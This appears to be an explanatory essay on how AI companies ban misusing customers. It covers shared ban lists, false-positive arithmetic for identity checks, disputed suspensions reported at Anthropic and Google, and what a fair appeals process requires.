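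Sharing bans between companies multiplies the effect of mistakes. Suppose ten AI companies each wrongly ban one in 1,000 honest customers a year, and their mistakes are unrelated. Someone who uses all ten has about a 1% chance each year of losing at least one account, but almost no chance of losing them all. If every company automatically honoured the others' bans, that person would have about a 1% chance each year of losing all ten accounts.

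The danger is smaller if companies treat an entry as a reason to investigate and then decide for themselves. They can also restrict the list to the most serious offences. When Uber and Lyft began sharing information about banned American drivers in 2021, they limited it to fatal physical assaults and the most serious sexual assaults.

A shared list also needs a way to recognise people. Account names and phone numbers are too easy to replace, so the list would have to rely on passports and company records. But Anthropic promises to share identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners, or where the law requires it. To build a shared list from passports, the company would have to change that promise or find a way to compare documents without revealing them. Even then, the list would mostly deter companies and individuals who have no other identity to use.

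### Why most of the people flagged may be honest

Misusers are usually a small minority of customers, so even a fairly accurate check can flag more honest people than misusers. If 1 million people sign up and 1% of them intend to misuse the model, a check that flags 80% of those and 2% of the honest people will flag 8,000 misusers and 19,800 honest people.

| | Bad | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | 10,000 | 990,000 |
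| Flagged | 8,000 | 19,800 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 970,200 |

The check flags 27,800 people, about 71% of whom are honest. If the platform bans them all, it stops four-fifths of the offenders but punishes more than two honest people for each offender it stops.

The platform could instead ask the people it flags for a document. Suppose 95% of the honest people and 10% of the offenders pass this second check. The platform then turns away 7,200 offenders and 990 honest people, so only 12% of those it rejects are honest. However, 2,800 offenders get in instead of 2,000, and all 19,800 of the honest people flagged have to take the second check.

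Appeals alone would correct fewer of the mistakes. If the platform banned everyone flagged, one in five of the honest people appealed, and 90% of their appeals succeeded, about 3,600 honest people would get their accounts back and 16,200 would not. One in five may be too high, since only about one in 29 of Anthropic's recent bans led to an appeal, although many of the banned customers were presumably guilty.

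### Two disputed suspensions

In October 2026 Russians living in New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia complained that Anthropic had banned them from Claude as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). One man, in New Zealand, had a four-year visa, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the ban. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand but not in Russia, and its policy on supported countries refers to where people are, not their nationality.

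A user in Georgia published the letter Anthropic had sent him. In it, the company said its automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" of violations of the usage policy and that staff had confirmed them, but it didn't specify any violation. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its article on 29 October.

These reports come from the users themselves, some of whom may have broken other rules. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check even though Anthropic does not serve China either, so a ban on certain nationalities would not explain every case. But if the users are right, they would have been better off not identifying themselves. Honest people who hear such stories may be reluctant to go through the check.

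Google admitted a mistake the following month, after it disabled the whole account of a developer named Noah while he was completing an ID check to use Antigravity, its coding app. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), millions of people saw his post about the ban, a Google DeepMind employee promised to fix the problem, and Noah had his account back within a day.

Google said the suspension was "a mistake on our part", caused by a false alarm in its systems for detecting hijacked accounts, and had nothing to do with his use of AI. The company said it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity before disabling only that service. It also promised to let more users recover their accounts by text message. That helps people like Noah, but people running fake accounts can pass this kind of check for a few cents.

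The reaction to the case shows another drawback of severe penalties. A Google account may hold someone's email, photos and the means to reset their other passwords, so several developers said they would keep Gemini away from their main account, and others suggested trying it from a disposable one. Fear of a wrongful ban gave these honest customers the same reason an offender has to use an easily replaced account.

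### What a fair appeal needs

An innocent person who is banned can often open another account. This may break the rules, but it limits the harm of a mistaken ban. Identity checks, single credentials and shared lists are meant to prevent people from opening replacement accounts, so the better they work, the more a wrongly banned person depends on the appeals process.

To appeal effectively, people need to know what they are accused of. The user in Georgia could hardly rebut unspecified "signals". If the problem was his location, a residence permit or rental contract might have settled it. Companies have some reason to be vague, since detailed explanations can help offenders avoid detection. But a company could name the rule and the approximate date of the offence without revealing how it detected the offence.

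The reviewer must also be able to change the result. According to OpenAI's page, nobody can manually override a verification result and the company gives no further details about individual decisions, although some customers may be able to retry or appeal. This is tolerable when the customer loses only a new feature and keeps existing access, but it would be unfair if the same result closed the account or went onto a shared list.

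A late correction may be of little use, because a small business whose app runs on one company's model could lose its customers in a week. It needs a deadline for the decision on its appeal, and perhaps limited access in the meantime if the suspected offence is minor. Someone suspected of preparing a serious attack should lose access to the model but could still download their data, as one of the users in Meduza's article was able to do after his ban. Customers who win their appeal should also get back any deposit and any fees for the time they were locked out, and the company should tell everyone who received the original accusation that it was wrong.

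People also need a way to challenge the company's decision if it rejects their appeal. Noah relied on a viral post and a promise from an employee, but most people have only the form, as Sharma pointed out. Article 30 gives traders whom a marketplace refuses or suspends over their identity details the right to complain to the marketplace and then take the dispute to an independent body. A similar right for API customers would matter most to those whose business depends on a single model.
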